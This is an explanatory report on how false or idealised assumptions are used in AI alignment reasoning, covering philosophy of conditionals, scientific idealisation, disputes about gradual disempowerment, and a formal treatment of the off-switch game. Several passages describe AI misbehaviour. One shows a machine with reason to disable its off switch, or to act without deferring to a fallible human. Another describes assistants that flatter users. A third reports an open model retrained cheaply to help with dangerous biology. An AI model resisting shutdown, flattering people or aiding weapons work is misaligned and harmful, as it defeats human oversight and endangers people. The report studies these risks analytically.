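# Counterfactual premises in reasoning about AI alignment: when a false or idealised assumption yields useful conclusions

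## What is a counterfactual premise, and how does it differ from a forecast?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Researchers who work on it often reason from assumptions they know to be false. For example, one might ask what would remain to be done if we knew exactly what people value. Nobody knows this, because people disagree about what matters, change their minds and misjudge their own wishes. The question can still be partly answered, since somebody would have to build a machine that acts on that knowledge and then check that it does. The assumption lets the researcher set aside which goals a machine should have and study separately how to make it pursue any particular goal.

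There is some reason to think that this second part of the problem is large. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* is the transcript of a talk given at Google by the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the alignment of very capable AI. He replaced human values with a much simpler goal, to make as much diamond as possible, and assumed he had an arbitrarily large computer. He still did not know how to build a system that would pursue the goal. If he was right, a perfect account of human values would not solve the whole problem, because the difficulty remains even when the goal can be stated in one line. This is one researcher's report of what his field did not know in 2017, and it does not prove that the problem is hard.

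Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* illustrates alignment with DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", a command on an old computer. A programmer whose instruction had produced an error could type DWIM, and the machine would try to work out what the programmer had meant. Alignment is the same problem for far more capable machines.

A counterfactual premise is a starting assumption that the reasoner believes is false but openly adopts to see what follows. Many counterfactual premises are idealisations, which simplify something real, for example by treating a surface as frictionless or assuming that a person never errs. Others add complications, as when a researcher who believes a model is well behaved supposes that it is secretly working against its operators.

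Philosophers use "counterfactual" a little more loosely than this report does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) applies it to any sentence of the form "if this were so, that would be so", including some whose "if" clause may be true. A doctor can say that if Jones had swallowed arsenic he would show exactly the symptoms he shows now, and mean it as evidence that he did. The economists Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson, in *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals*, reserve the word for cases where the speaker knows the "if" clause to be false. This report's usage is closer to theirs, but requires only that the speaker believe the clause is false.

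It also matters that a counterfactual premise is assumed openly. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, warns of assumptions that nobody has checked. For example, a sociologist who runs a randomised survey may assume without noticing that the fine structure of people's social networks doesn't affect what the survey is studying. If it does, the sociologist will confidently misread the results. A counterfactual premise can be just as false, but its user has written it down as false and so knows where to look when the conclusion seems odd.

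Whether a premise is counterfactual depends on who is using it. *Alignment is not all you need* discusses the challenges that would remain "even if we solve alignment perfectly", and *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2026) calls these post-alignment problems. An earlier version, *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, adds that there are several and that failing to solve even one could be catastrophic. For most readers, the premise of a perfect solution is plainly false today. But Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thinks current strategies will be enough. He holds something close to the same premise as a forecast, and he acted on it. Someone who assumes alignment is solved only to study what comes afterwards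 would not have that reason to leave.

Stuart Armstrong uses "counterfactual" in a different sense in *A counterfactual and hypothetical note on AI safety design* (2015). He designs some AIs to believe, or act as if they believed, something incorrect, because he thinks a counterfactual should be easier to define for a machine than human happiness. This report is instead about what researchers assume in their own reasoning.

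### Forecasts, approximations and stories

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, which the forecaster either believes or gives a probability. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document for British policymakers, includes the forecast that the performance and safety of AI systems will become harder to evaluate as the systems become more capable. In 2030, anybody can look back and judge whether the office was right. We cannot answer the question about perfectly known values by waiting, so the answer has to rest on argument or on experiments with something that resembles the imagined case.

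A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if some other event, itself a real possibility, happens first. The same document sets out five scenarios for 2030. In one, Take-Off, AI progress accelerates sharply, safety loses priority as developers race, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office stresses that its scenarios are not predictions and attaches no likelihoods to them, but it did require them to be plausible. For the first edition, its team took five large uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They discarded the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. (The 2026 edition keeps the general method but has six uncertainties.) A ministry studies Take-Off partly to prepare for it, whereas nobody is preparing for unlimited computing power. The team would have discarded a scenario with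 unlimited computing power as implausible, but a researcher can assume it without needing it to be plausible.

English grammar marks this difference only faintly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two sentences about President Kennedy's death. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. Now suppose that an AI model has passed every safety test its developer ran. Then "if this model is misaligned, the tests missed it" has to be true. "If this model had been misaligned, the tests would have missed it" is a much more worrying claim, and it is false if the tests are any good. In the first sentence the speaker takes it as fact that the model passed and asks what else might be true, while in the second the speaker imagines a different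 model and lets the test results change with it.

Forecasts and counterfactual premises can also occur inside one another. The British scenarios leave out any policy intervention by the UK government so that policymakers can test their own policies against them. Each scenario may be plausible in other respects, but the office very probably does not expect its government to do nothing about AI until 2030, especially since it wrote the document to help that government act. The Transformer article contains a similar example. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, "even assuming no further progress is made on alignment". Plenty of people are working on alignment, so the assumption is almost certainly false, and Dalrymple was not predicting that their research would stop.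 The assumption shows that his new figure does not depend on their success.

A counterfactual premise also differs from an approximation that its user knows to be close. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot misleads users about what it has done. The team draws 10,000 conversations at random, has people check them, and treats the rate in the sample as the rate in all conversations. This assumption is strictly false, since the two rates will almost never match exactly, but it is harmless because the team can calculate how far apart they are likely to be. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Here that maximum is 0.005, so in about nineteen samples out of twenty the sample rate will be within one percentage point of the true rate. This calculation does not cover errors by the people who check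 the conversations.

The assumption of unlimited computing power has no comparable margin. Every real computer falls infinitely short of it, and a reasoner who uses it is not claiming that the gap is small, so if the conclusion is sound, it must be for some other reason. The same idealisation can serve as an approximation or as a counterfactual premise, which is perhaps why people confuse the two. "There is no friction" is a good approximation for a puck on an air table. It is badly wrong for a crate on gravel, but a physics teacher may still start from it to show what gravity alone would do.

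Accuracy matters little in a story meant to persuade. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water long after the cauldron is full. The speaker in the MIRI talk offered this as a better picture of AI risk than the Terminator, and called it "pretty realistic" for fiction about AI. Such a story makes a kind of failure easy to imagine, and it may convince listeners without their knowing which details persuaded them.

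The speaker also gave a separate argument that depends on neither enchantment nor the film. Suppose the broom's program scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, and looks for actions that make the expected score as high as possible. If the probability that the cauldron is full is 99.9%, one more pail may still raise it slightly, for example because there might be a leak. The score contains no penalty for flooding the workshop. Mickey's own preferences would include one. In the speaker's half-joking version, a flood loses 10 points, a death loses a million, and a funny outcome earns 0.2. A fair way to separate the argument from the story in other cases is to remove the vivid details and see whether any reasoning is left. Counterfactual premises are often presented as stories, which does no harm if the argument holds without them.

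### Why ordinary "if, then" logic does not help

Somebody who has taken a first course in logic may object that anything follows from a false assumption. The objection is nearly right for the "if, then" taught in that course, which logicians call the material conditional. "If P then Q" counts as false when P is true and Q is false, and as true in every other case. "If computers have unlimited power, then alignment is easy" therefore counts as true simply because computers do not have unlimited power.

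| P | Q | If P then Q | If P then not Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true |

Computers do not have unlimited power, so only the last two rows apply, and the conditional is true in both. "If computers are unlimited, alignment is easy" is therefore true, and so is "if computers are unlimited, alignment is not easy". Logicians call this vacuous truth. We learn nothing about alignment from either conditional, because it would be true with any sentence in place of Q. The university teaching page *Counterfactual Conditionals* points out that people who disagree over two such claims do not think both are right.

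No truth table can solve the problem. The original 2019 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows why with two sentences about the singer Janis Joplin, who died in 1970. "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" is false, given what she thought of consumerism. "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would metabolize food" is true. Both halves of each sentence are false. Since a truth table assigns a value based only on whether the halves are true or false, it must give the two sentences the same value.

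The material conditional also gives poor results when we assign probabilities. Its probability is 1 minus the probability that P is true and Q false, so it can never be lower than the probability that P is false. If a reader gives Take-Off a 5% chance, then "if Take-Off happens, misaligned systems will do severe harm" and "if Take-Off happens, they will do no severe harm" must each get at least 95%. For unlimited computing power, which has a 0% chance, both conditionals get 100%. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, describes a view that fits actual judgement better. On this view, to assert a conditional is to assert its second half under the supposition of the first, and one can be more or less sure of it. Edgington finds the strongest evidence for this view in such uncertain judgements, and asks whether it extends from ordinary conditionals to counterfactual ones.

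A counterfactual conditional makes a stronger claim than a material one. On the most popular account among philosophers, it is true if its second half holds in the situations that make its first half true but otherwise differ as little as possible from reality. Philosophers have long disputed what counts as "as little as possible". On this account, a false first half does not automatically make the sentence true. "If computers were unlimited, alignment would be easy" and "if computers were unlimited, alignment would not be easy" cannot both be true, provided that the first half describes something possible. Evidence can therefore count for or against such claims. The speaker in the diamond example assumed he had an unlimited computer and still could not find a program that worked, which is evidence against the first claim, although somebody cleverer might yet find one.

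The objection from logic still leaves a difficulty. A researcher who adds "computers are unlimited" to everything else she believes contradicts herself, since she also believes that chips are scarce and that large calculations take time. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. She therefore has to set aside some of her true beliefs during the argument, and she needs a reason for dropping those and keeping the rest. Anyone using or judging a counterfactual premise has to ask when it is useful to assume something false, what else must change with it, and how the result stays relevant to the problems of real AI systems.

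## How can a false assumption support a true conclusion?

In a valid argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. One false premise removes the guarantee, though the conclusion may still be true by luck. Someone who believes that all mammals live in the sea can correctly conclude that whales do. For a counterfactual premise to support a conclusion more reliably than luck, the argument must depend on some true statement that the false one stands in for. A physics teacher who says "there is no air" may be relying on the fact that the air's effect is too small for anyone in the room to measure. A researcher who says "suppose we knew exactly what people value" may be relying on the fact that this knowledge could not make her job harder.

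A false assumption can help support a true conclusion in at least five ways. Reasoners can assume the task is easier than it is, give a coherent counterexample to a general claim, use an assumption so close to the truth that the error hardly matters, compare models that are false in different ways, or set one difficulty aside to examine the others. Each way has its own condition, and an argument can meet one condition while failing the rest.

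### Making the task easier

Suppose a software company wants one engineer to read every line of code that its AI systems write. Assume she reads a line a second, never makes a mistake and never sleeps. A day has 86,400 seconds, so she reads 86,400 lines a day. If the systems write a million lines a day, she can't keep up, and neither could anyone the company could actually hire. Every assumption about her is false, but the conclusion follows as long as no real engineer would do better than she does.

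This is a bounding argument. If nobody can do something under a false assumption that makes it easier, nobody can do it in reality either. The diamond example from the MIRI talk has the same form, since a one-line goal and an arbitrarily large computer can only make the task easier. Many arguments that assume unlimited computing power also have this form.

The premise must not make the task harder, so people must still be able to achieve anything with the assumed advantage that they could achieve without it. This is usually a safe assumption if the person who gets the advantage can ignore it, as a tireless engineer can still choose to rest, but not if the premise also helps an opponent. Suppose every AI system answered every question fully and truthfully. A safety inspector could ask a company's model about hidden defects, but a poisoner could also ask it about poisons. Even if people in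 that world could not keep themselves safe, we might still be able to, because poisoners in our world get less help.

A bounding argument also works in only one direction. If the systems wrote 50,000 lines a day, the tireless engineer could keep up, but the company could conclude almost nothing from this about a real engineer, who needs breaks.

### Finding one coherent case

A single possible counterexample, even an invented one, disproves a claim about what must always happen. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess published a paradox about road traffic. It disproves a claim that sounds almost self-evident: if everybody has an AI assistant that finds them the best option available, a new option can't leave everybody worse off.

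Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city every morning. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a wide road. The southern route follows a wide road and then crosses another narrow bridge. Each wide road takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic, and each bridge takes one minute for every hundred drivers who use it. The drivers split evenly, so each bridge takes 20 minutes and each trip takes 65.

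The city now builds a link from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one, so short that it takes no time to drive. Crossing a bridge takes at most 40 minutes, even when everybody uses it, which is still faster than taking a wide road. Every assistant therefore sends its driver over both bridges, and every trip takes 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before the link was built. This happens even though each assistant has served its user flawlessly, since no driver could do better alone. Swapping either bridge for a wide road would make the trip 85 minutes.

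The claim fails even though no city has roads like these, because it was supposed to hold wherever assistants serve their users well. An imagined case can refute a claim only if the claim covers that case. The paradox doesn't refute the claim that navigation assistants usually save people time, which only data from real roads could test. The case must also be coherent. A machine can't fully obey two people who want opposite things, so a story about one that does can't refute anything. Even a coherent case shows only that something can happen, though people who find it vivid tend to start treating it as likely.

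### Being only slightly wrong

A pendulum of length *L* obeys the equation θ″ = −(*g*/*L*) sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Replacing sin θ with θ makes the equation easy to solve and gives the time for one full swing as *T*₀ = 2π√(*L*/*g*), however wide the swing. For a pendulum one metre long, that is about 2.01 seconds.

The premise that sin θ equals θ is false at every angle except zero. We can calculate its effect on the answer because the true period is *T*₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …), where θ₀ is the widest angle in radians.

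| Widest angle from the vertical | How much longer the true period is than the formula gives |
|---|---|
| 10° | 0.2% |
| 30° | 1.7% |
| 60° | 7.3% |
| 90° | 18% |
| 170° | 144% |

This kind of reasoning works only if the conclusion changes little when the premise is slightly wrong. A 10-degree swing meets that condition, but at 90 degrees the premise is more than slightly wrong. How much error is too much depends on the purpose. Nobody in a classroom would notice an error of 0.2%, but a clockmaker who relied on the formula for a 10-degree swing would build a clock that loses nearly three minutes a day.

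Sometimes a tiny error in the premise makes a large difference to the conclusion. A pendulum balanced exactly upright never falls, but one that starts slightly off vertical soon does. In alignment research, this possibility matters for the off-switch game, a simple model of a machine that can let a person switch it off, where the idealised assumption is that the person never makes mistakes.

The philosopher John Norton argues in *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) that an extreme premise can be unsafe even when real systems can come as close to it as we like. In one of his examples, a ball of radius 1 is stretched in one direction, keeping its waist the same, until each tip is a distance *a* from the centre. The ratio of its surface area to its volume is 3 for the original ball, about 2.37 when *a* is 10, and about 2.356 when *a* is 100. As *a* grows, the ratio approaches 3π/4, which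 is also about 2.356.

As the ball stretches, any fixed section of its surface gets closer and closer to a cylinder of radius 1, so the natural limit is an infinitely long cylinder. Each unit of the cylinder's length has a surface area of 2π and a volume of π, so its ratio of surface area to volume is 2. But every stretched ball, however long, has a ratio above 2.35. The ratios differ because a stretched ball always tapers towards its tips, over a length that grows with the ball, while the cylinder doesn't taper.

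Norton distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of the real system, from an idealisation, which is a second, invented system that stands in for it. (This report uses "idealisation" more broadly.) Following the ratio as the ball gets longer gives a good approximation for very long balls, but using the infinite cylinder's ratio gives the wrong answer for all of them. Anyone who reasons from an infinitely fast computer or a person with exactly zero error should therefore check that the conclusion also holds for very fast computers and very small errors.

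### Do assumptions need to be realistic?

Economists argued about false assumptions before alignment researchers did. In the 1940s some of them questioned managers and found that firms did not make the calculations that the theory of profit maximisation seemed to require. Milton Friedman replied in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953) that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions come true in the area it is meant for, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He imagined a theory that each leaf of a tree positions itself as if it were trying to catch as much sunlight as possible. Leaves do not try to do this, but the theory correctly predicts that they grow more densely on the sunny side. He also said that important theories tend to have wildly inaccurate assumptions, because they explain a lot with very little.

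Friedman is partly right, since nobody would give up the pendulum formula just because sin θ isn't θ. But his test needs predictions that somebody can check, and the premises in this report are often about machines that nobody has built. There is no record of successful predictions about superintelligent AIs, for example. Even a good record would be weak evidence about new conditions unless we knew why the theory had worked. The leaf theory might mislead us about a tree whose leaves had stopped growing, since a fully grown leaf doesn't move to a better place when its neighbour falls off.

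Alan Musgrave's reply, "'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory" (1981), is more useful here. He points out that one sentence can be used to make three different claims. Suppose a team studying a chatbot writes, "We assume that users do not lie to it." The team may mean that lies are too rare to change the results, that the results apply only to honest users, or that the study starts with honest users and a later version will include liars.

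On the first reading, the team is claiming that lies don't change the results, which may well be true and which data could refute. On the second, the results apply only to honest users, so they are worthless if there are none. Musgrave used this point against Friedman, arguing that a theory is not profound if it applies only under conditions that never occur. On the third, the team has promised further work, and we can't say what the results mean for real users until somebody does it. Musgrave also noticed that an assumption can shift from one reading to another. If data show that lies do change the results, the team can retreat to "honest users only", and then to "this was only a first step". That is acceptable as long as the team says it has changed its claim.

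Ernan McMullin's "Galilean Idealization" (1985) explains how removing a simplification from a model can provide evidence for the model. In one of his examples, Niels Bohr first modelled the atom with a fixed nucleus, as if it were infinitely heavy. On that assumption, certain frequencies in the light from helium that has lost one electron should be exactly four times those of hydrogen. The measured ratio was about 4.0016. Bohr then let the nucleus move slightly, as any body of finite mass must, and got 4.00163. The correction followed from the model itself and was not chosen to fit the measurement. McMullin takes success of this kind as evidence that the simple model had got something right about atoms.

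Some idealisations are not meant to be corrected. Michael Weisberg's "Three Kinds of Idealization" (2007) uses "Galilean" for those that make a problem manageable and that the scientist hopes to remove later, and "minimalist" for those that deliberately include only the factors that make the difference. The Ising model, for example, treats a magnet as a grid of arrows that point up or down and influence their neighbours. It omits nearly everything about iron, but it explains why magnetism can appear suddenly as a metal cools, and more detail about iron would not improve the explanation. A critic of a minimalist model therefore has to show that what it omits would have changed the answer.

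### Comparing models that are false in different ways

Weisberg's third kind of idealisation uses several models that contradict one another, as weather services do when they run different simulations of the same storm. The idea owes much to the biologist Richard Levins, who argued in "The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology" (1966) that no model of a complicated population can be general, realistic and precise at once. He advised building several models with different simplifications and trusting what they agree on. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He used three quite different models to argue that species in uncertain environments evolve to live under a wide range of conditions.

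The important word in his slogan is "independent". Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all the errors come from one shared assumption, the chance is still 20%, and the second and third models add nothing. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised this objection to Levins in 1993, arguing that if we know every model is false, agreement among them may reflect a shared assumption rather than a fact about nature.

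Levins's method can still help if somebody looks for the shared assumption and changes it. This is hard in alignment because people who write about future AI read one another and often start from the same assumptions. If scenarios from three groups all assume rapid progress, they don't give three independent reasons to expect trouble.

### Supposing that alignment is solved

An isolating assumption sets one difficulty aside so that the reasoner can study the others. Pumping the air out of a glass tube does this physically, so that a coin and a feather dropped inside fall side by side. The result carries over to the outside world if the missing factor doesn't affect the others, or if the reasoner can add its effect back afterwards. Isolation goes wrong when removing one difficulty changes the rest. A family budgeting for the year after the father recovers from an illness might remove the medical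 bills and conclude that it still can't pay the rent, forgetting that he would also be earning once he was well.

The premise that alignment is solved carries this risk. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls the work of solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse "Phase 1", and the problem that remains if Phase 1 succeeds "Phase 2". Writers have put several quite different problems in Phase 2, and they assume different degrees of success in Phase 1.

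In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) assume that AI improves step by step and that no group of AI systems plots to take over, but they don't assume that alignment is fully solved. They argue that people could still permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

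The argument starts from why institutions serve people. One reason is that people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that institutions need people's labour and spending. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. A firm that ignored what people want would lose its customers, and customers have money mainly because other firms need their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and they also lose their spending power unless somebody redistributes income on an unprecedented scale.

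Governments are in a similar position. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and have less need to listen to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states that live on the profits of AI. Automating the police would also remove a safeguard, since human officers sometimes refuse orders. Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, the obvious remedy, would make people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. All this could happen, they say, while each AI system does what its local instructions require. In the morning traffic example, too, every assistant performs well and the result is still bad.

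Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, instead assumes that somebody has built artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. He worries about the power such systems confer, whether or not people control them. He asks whether there might be a "recipe for ruin", a technology cheap and simple enough for a small group to make and capable of killing most of humanity. No one knows of such a recipe, but superintelligent systems might find one quickly if it exists. In his scenario, a doomsday cult asks for help with a biological weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with over 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, had such a motive and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes.

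Most people first answer that an aligned system would refuse to help the cult. Nielsen replies that the cult would use a different system. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and others, who retrained an openly available model for only a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful with dangerous biology. He also argues that safety is not a property of a system alone. Safe matches do not make a town safe from fire, because the town also needs building codes, fire engines and much else. So he grants that some AI systems are aligned, and the problem he raises comes from all the others.

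He also claims that alignment work has probably made things worse, because it makes AI a more attractive product and so speeds up the race to build it. This is a claim about today's AI industry and does not follow from the premise. The success of ChatGPT gives it some support, but to establish it one would have to know how fast the race would have gone without alignment work.

Conitzer assumes the most in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*. He assumes that each kind of alignment he considers is technically possible, and asks whether we would like the result. He supposes an AI that is to us as we are to ants, and imagines humans whom ants have somehow managed to align with themselves. These humans are aligned in the sense that they do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. The story is told in seven short memoirs by these humans.

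In the first scenario, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so nobody knows what to do when the ants begin to die in large numbers. In another, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover the countryside with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies so that there is always one to spear. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. In a third, the humans may take only actions that an ant would recognise. They understand the fungus that is killing the colonies and lead infected ants away, but they may not use an antifungal drug.

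In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants should travel at nearly the speed of light, and it is not clear that there was a right answer. Conitzer concludes that no version looks completely satisfactory. The remaining problem is that a superintelligent AI would have options our concepts don't fit.

This works as a bounding argument because supposing that alignment is feasible can only help the attempts. However, seven failures don't prove that an eighth attempt would fail, and Conitzer says he may have missed something. He also suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, one whose reasoning people could follow with effort and help. If so, his conclusion may not apply to their work.

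These three arguments all conclude that aligning individual systems would not be enough, but they don't support one another in the way Levins recommended. Their conclusions have little else in common, and all three assume machines that surpass people at most of what people do. Someone who doubts that such machines are coming therefore has no reason to find the agreement persuasive.

### Would aligned AI solve the remaining problems too?

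The main objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that it overlooks a benefit of its own assumption. If alignment were solved, people would have extremely capable and honest advisers that could help with whatever problems were left. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author describes as very rough, makes this objection.

The critic accepts that wages may disappear, but argues that people would still receive income from the capital they own, and their AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could tax them. As long as people have most of the money, they decide which films and ideas sell. Truthful assistants would warn the heads of leading governments and AI companies that their present course ends in disaster. Cooperation would be easier because there would be only a few dozen of these leaders and they would deal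 with one another repeatedly. The critic also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at over a hundred times human speed.

This is a strong reply to the claim that everybody would lose power, but it concedes that people without capital could. Ownership of capital is very unequal, and the critic expects the same pressures to concentrate power in a small elite. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

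The critic also tries to make the best case for the other side, with a story in which about twenty companies make the leading AI systems and hundreds of others adapt them for sale. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and give them an edge over other people, so companies put less effort into truthfulness. Cautious people use AI less, and their share of the economy shrinks. People begin to say that if an AI wants to spend resources on something pointless, that is its own business. The story is one coherent case against the claim that humanity can lose control only to AI systems that seek power. It doesn't refute the claim that some kind of misalignment is necessary, because the assistants in it are misaligned.

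Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to a different omission. In his view, scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening and organise against it, perhaps violently and perhaps before the machines arrive. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that this is not certain, because pressure in one domain spills over into the others. But Jedlička is right that they spend far more effort on what drives the decline than on what might reverse it. The omission matters most if we read the scenario as a forecast. An argument about which way the incentives push can leave out resistance, as long as nobody uses it to predict the outcome.

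The argument over aligned advisers is harder to settle because people mean different things by "solved". The table lists four meanings, each adding to the one above it.

| What "alignment is solved" includes | Could people gradually lose their influence? (Kulveit and colleagues) | Could a small group use AI to cause mass death? (Nielsen) | Could the AI have options that our concepts don't fit? (Conitzer) |
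|---|---|---|---|
| Each AI does the tasks its owner sets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each AI also tells its owner the truth and serves the owner's long-term interests | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can obtain an AI that would help with mass killing | Disputed | Not in this way | Yes |
| AI systems bring about what humanity would want if it understood everything | No, by definition | No, by definition | Yes, and it is unclear whether there is a fact about what humanity would want |

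On the last meaning, aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment by definition, assuming people would not want it. The first meaning also leaves little to argue about, because an AI can do its task without warning anyone about anything. Nielsen's problem disappears at the third row. "Phase 1" ends at roughly the same point, because it includes defence against catastrophic misuse.

The disagreement is over the second row, which depends on whether owners would want truthful advice, whether they would act on it, and whether they could agree with their rivals to stop. In the traffic example, 4,000 honest assistants could tell their drivers that the new link was making everybody late. Each driver would still save time by using it, so they would all have to agree to stop and keep to it. The critic thinks a few dozen leaders could make and keep such an agreement. The critic also grants that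 gradual disempowerment is most worth worrying about if people know how to make AI truthful but choose not to.

The word "owner" is also ambiguous. An AI that works for a tax office might serve its revenue targets, the minister in charge or the taxpayers, and somebody could call it aligned in each case. The critic asks why leaders with truthful assistants would let themselves lose power, which assumes that the assistants work for the leaders. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about AI systems that faithfully serve an institution after it no longer needs people.

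## What happens to a conclusion when an ideal assumption is relaxed?

The dispute over truthful assistants is hard to settle partly because the two sides change several assumptions at once. In a mathematical model, researchers can relax one false assumption at a time by replacing it with one nearer the truth, then check whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the original assumption was essential.

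Relaxing an ideal assumption matters most when the conclusion is reassuring, because a success that depends on easier conditions may not hold in reality. For example, a proof that a machine will behave well around people who never make mistakes doesn't show how it will behave around real people.

### A robot that can disable its off switch

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot is considering one action, which is worth some amount *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only beliefs about it. The robot wants whatever outcome is best for her, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while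 she decides whether to stop it.

| Robot's move | Value if the human would allow the action | Value if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the human is perfectly rational, so that she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting then yields max(*U*, 0), the larger of *U* and 0. Acting yields *U* and switching off yields 0, and neither can exceed the larger of the two. Since this holds for every value of *U*, it also holds on average, whatever the robot believes:

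E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can expect without the human. Waiting is therefore never worse. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better, because the human's decision gives the robot information.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. On average, acting yields 6 − 4 = 2, and waiting yields 6 because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore expects to gain 4 more by leaving its switch alone than by acting.

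### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting yields 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4, so the robot will wait even for someone who gets one decision in three wrong.

That changes if the robot is more confident.

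| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 0.05 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 0.01 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | never (a tie if *e* is 0) |

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot waits for a person only if that person is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted.

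The assumption of perfect rationality is therefore much stronger than necessary for a robot that is unsure of *U*, but it is essential for one that is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for a certain robot only if the human never errs, so even a tiny error rate changes what the robot does. Their example of a justified refusal is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Without perfect rationality, a robot still has a reason to accept correction from people whose judgement adds something to its own. This is less comforting than the theorem, because a robot usually becomes more confident as it learns about its user, which weakens that reason.

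The constant error rate is also an idealisation, and it makes the robot look less cooperative than it might be, because people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. In Musgrave's terms, perfect rationality was only a first step for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who went on to model a human who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 3.4, she is wrong about 5% of the time when the stakes are 10 and about 43% of the time when they are 1. The limit on her error rate also depends on the size of the possible harm. If the robot is still 95% sure but a bad action had a value of −100 instead of −10, acting would be worth 4.5 and waiting 9.5 − 14.5*e*, so the limit would rise from 5% to about 34%.

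If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best move is

σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, π′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and she responds strongly to the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both the bell curve and this pattern of human error unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality. That choice depends on only five statistics, so the trade-off between the robot's doubt and the human's mistakes doesn't depend on those two assumptions.

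A designer might respond by making the robot doubt itself more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants does less good for its user. Asking also takes up the human's time. At 95% confidence, asking even a perfect human adds only 0.5, so the robot would skip the question if her time were worth more than that.

### When the robot is wrong about what the human values

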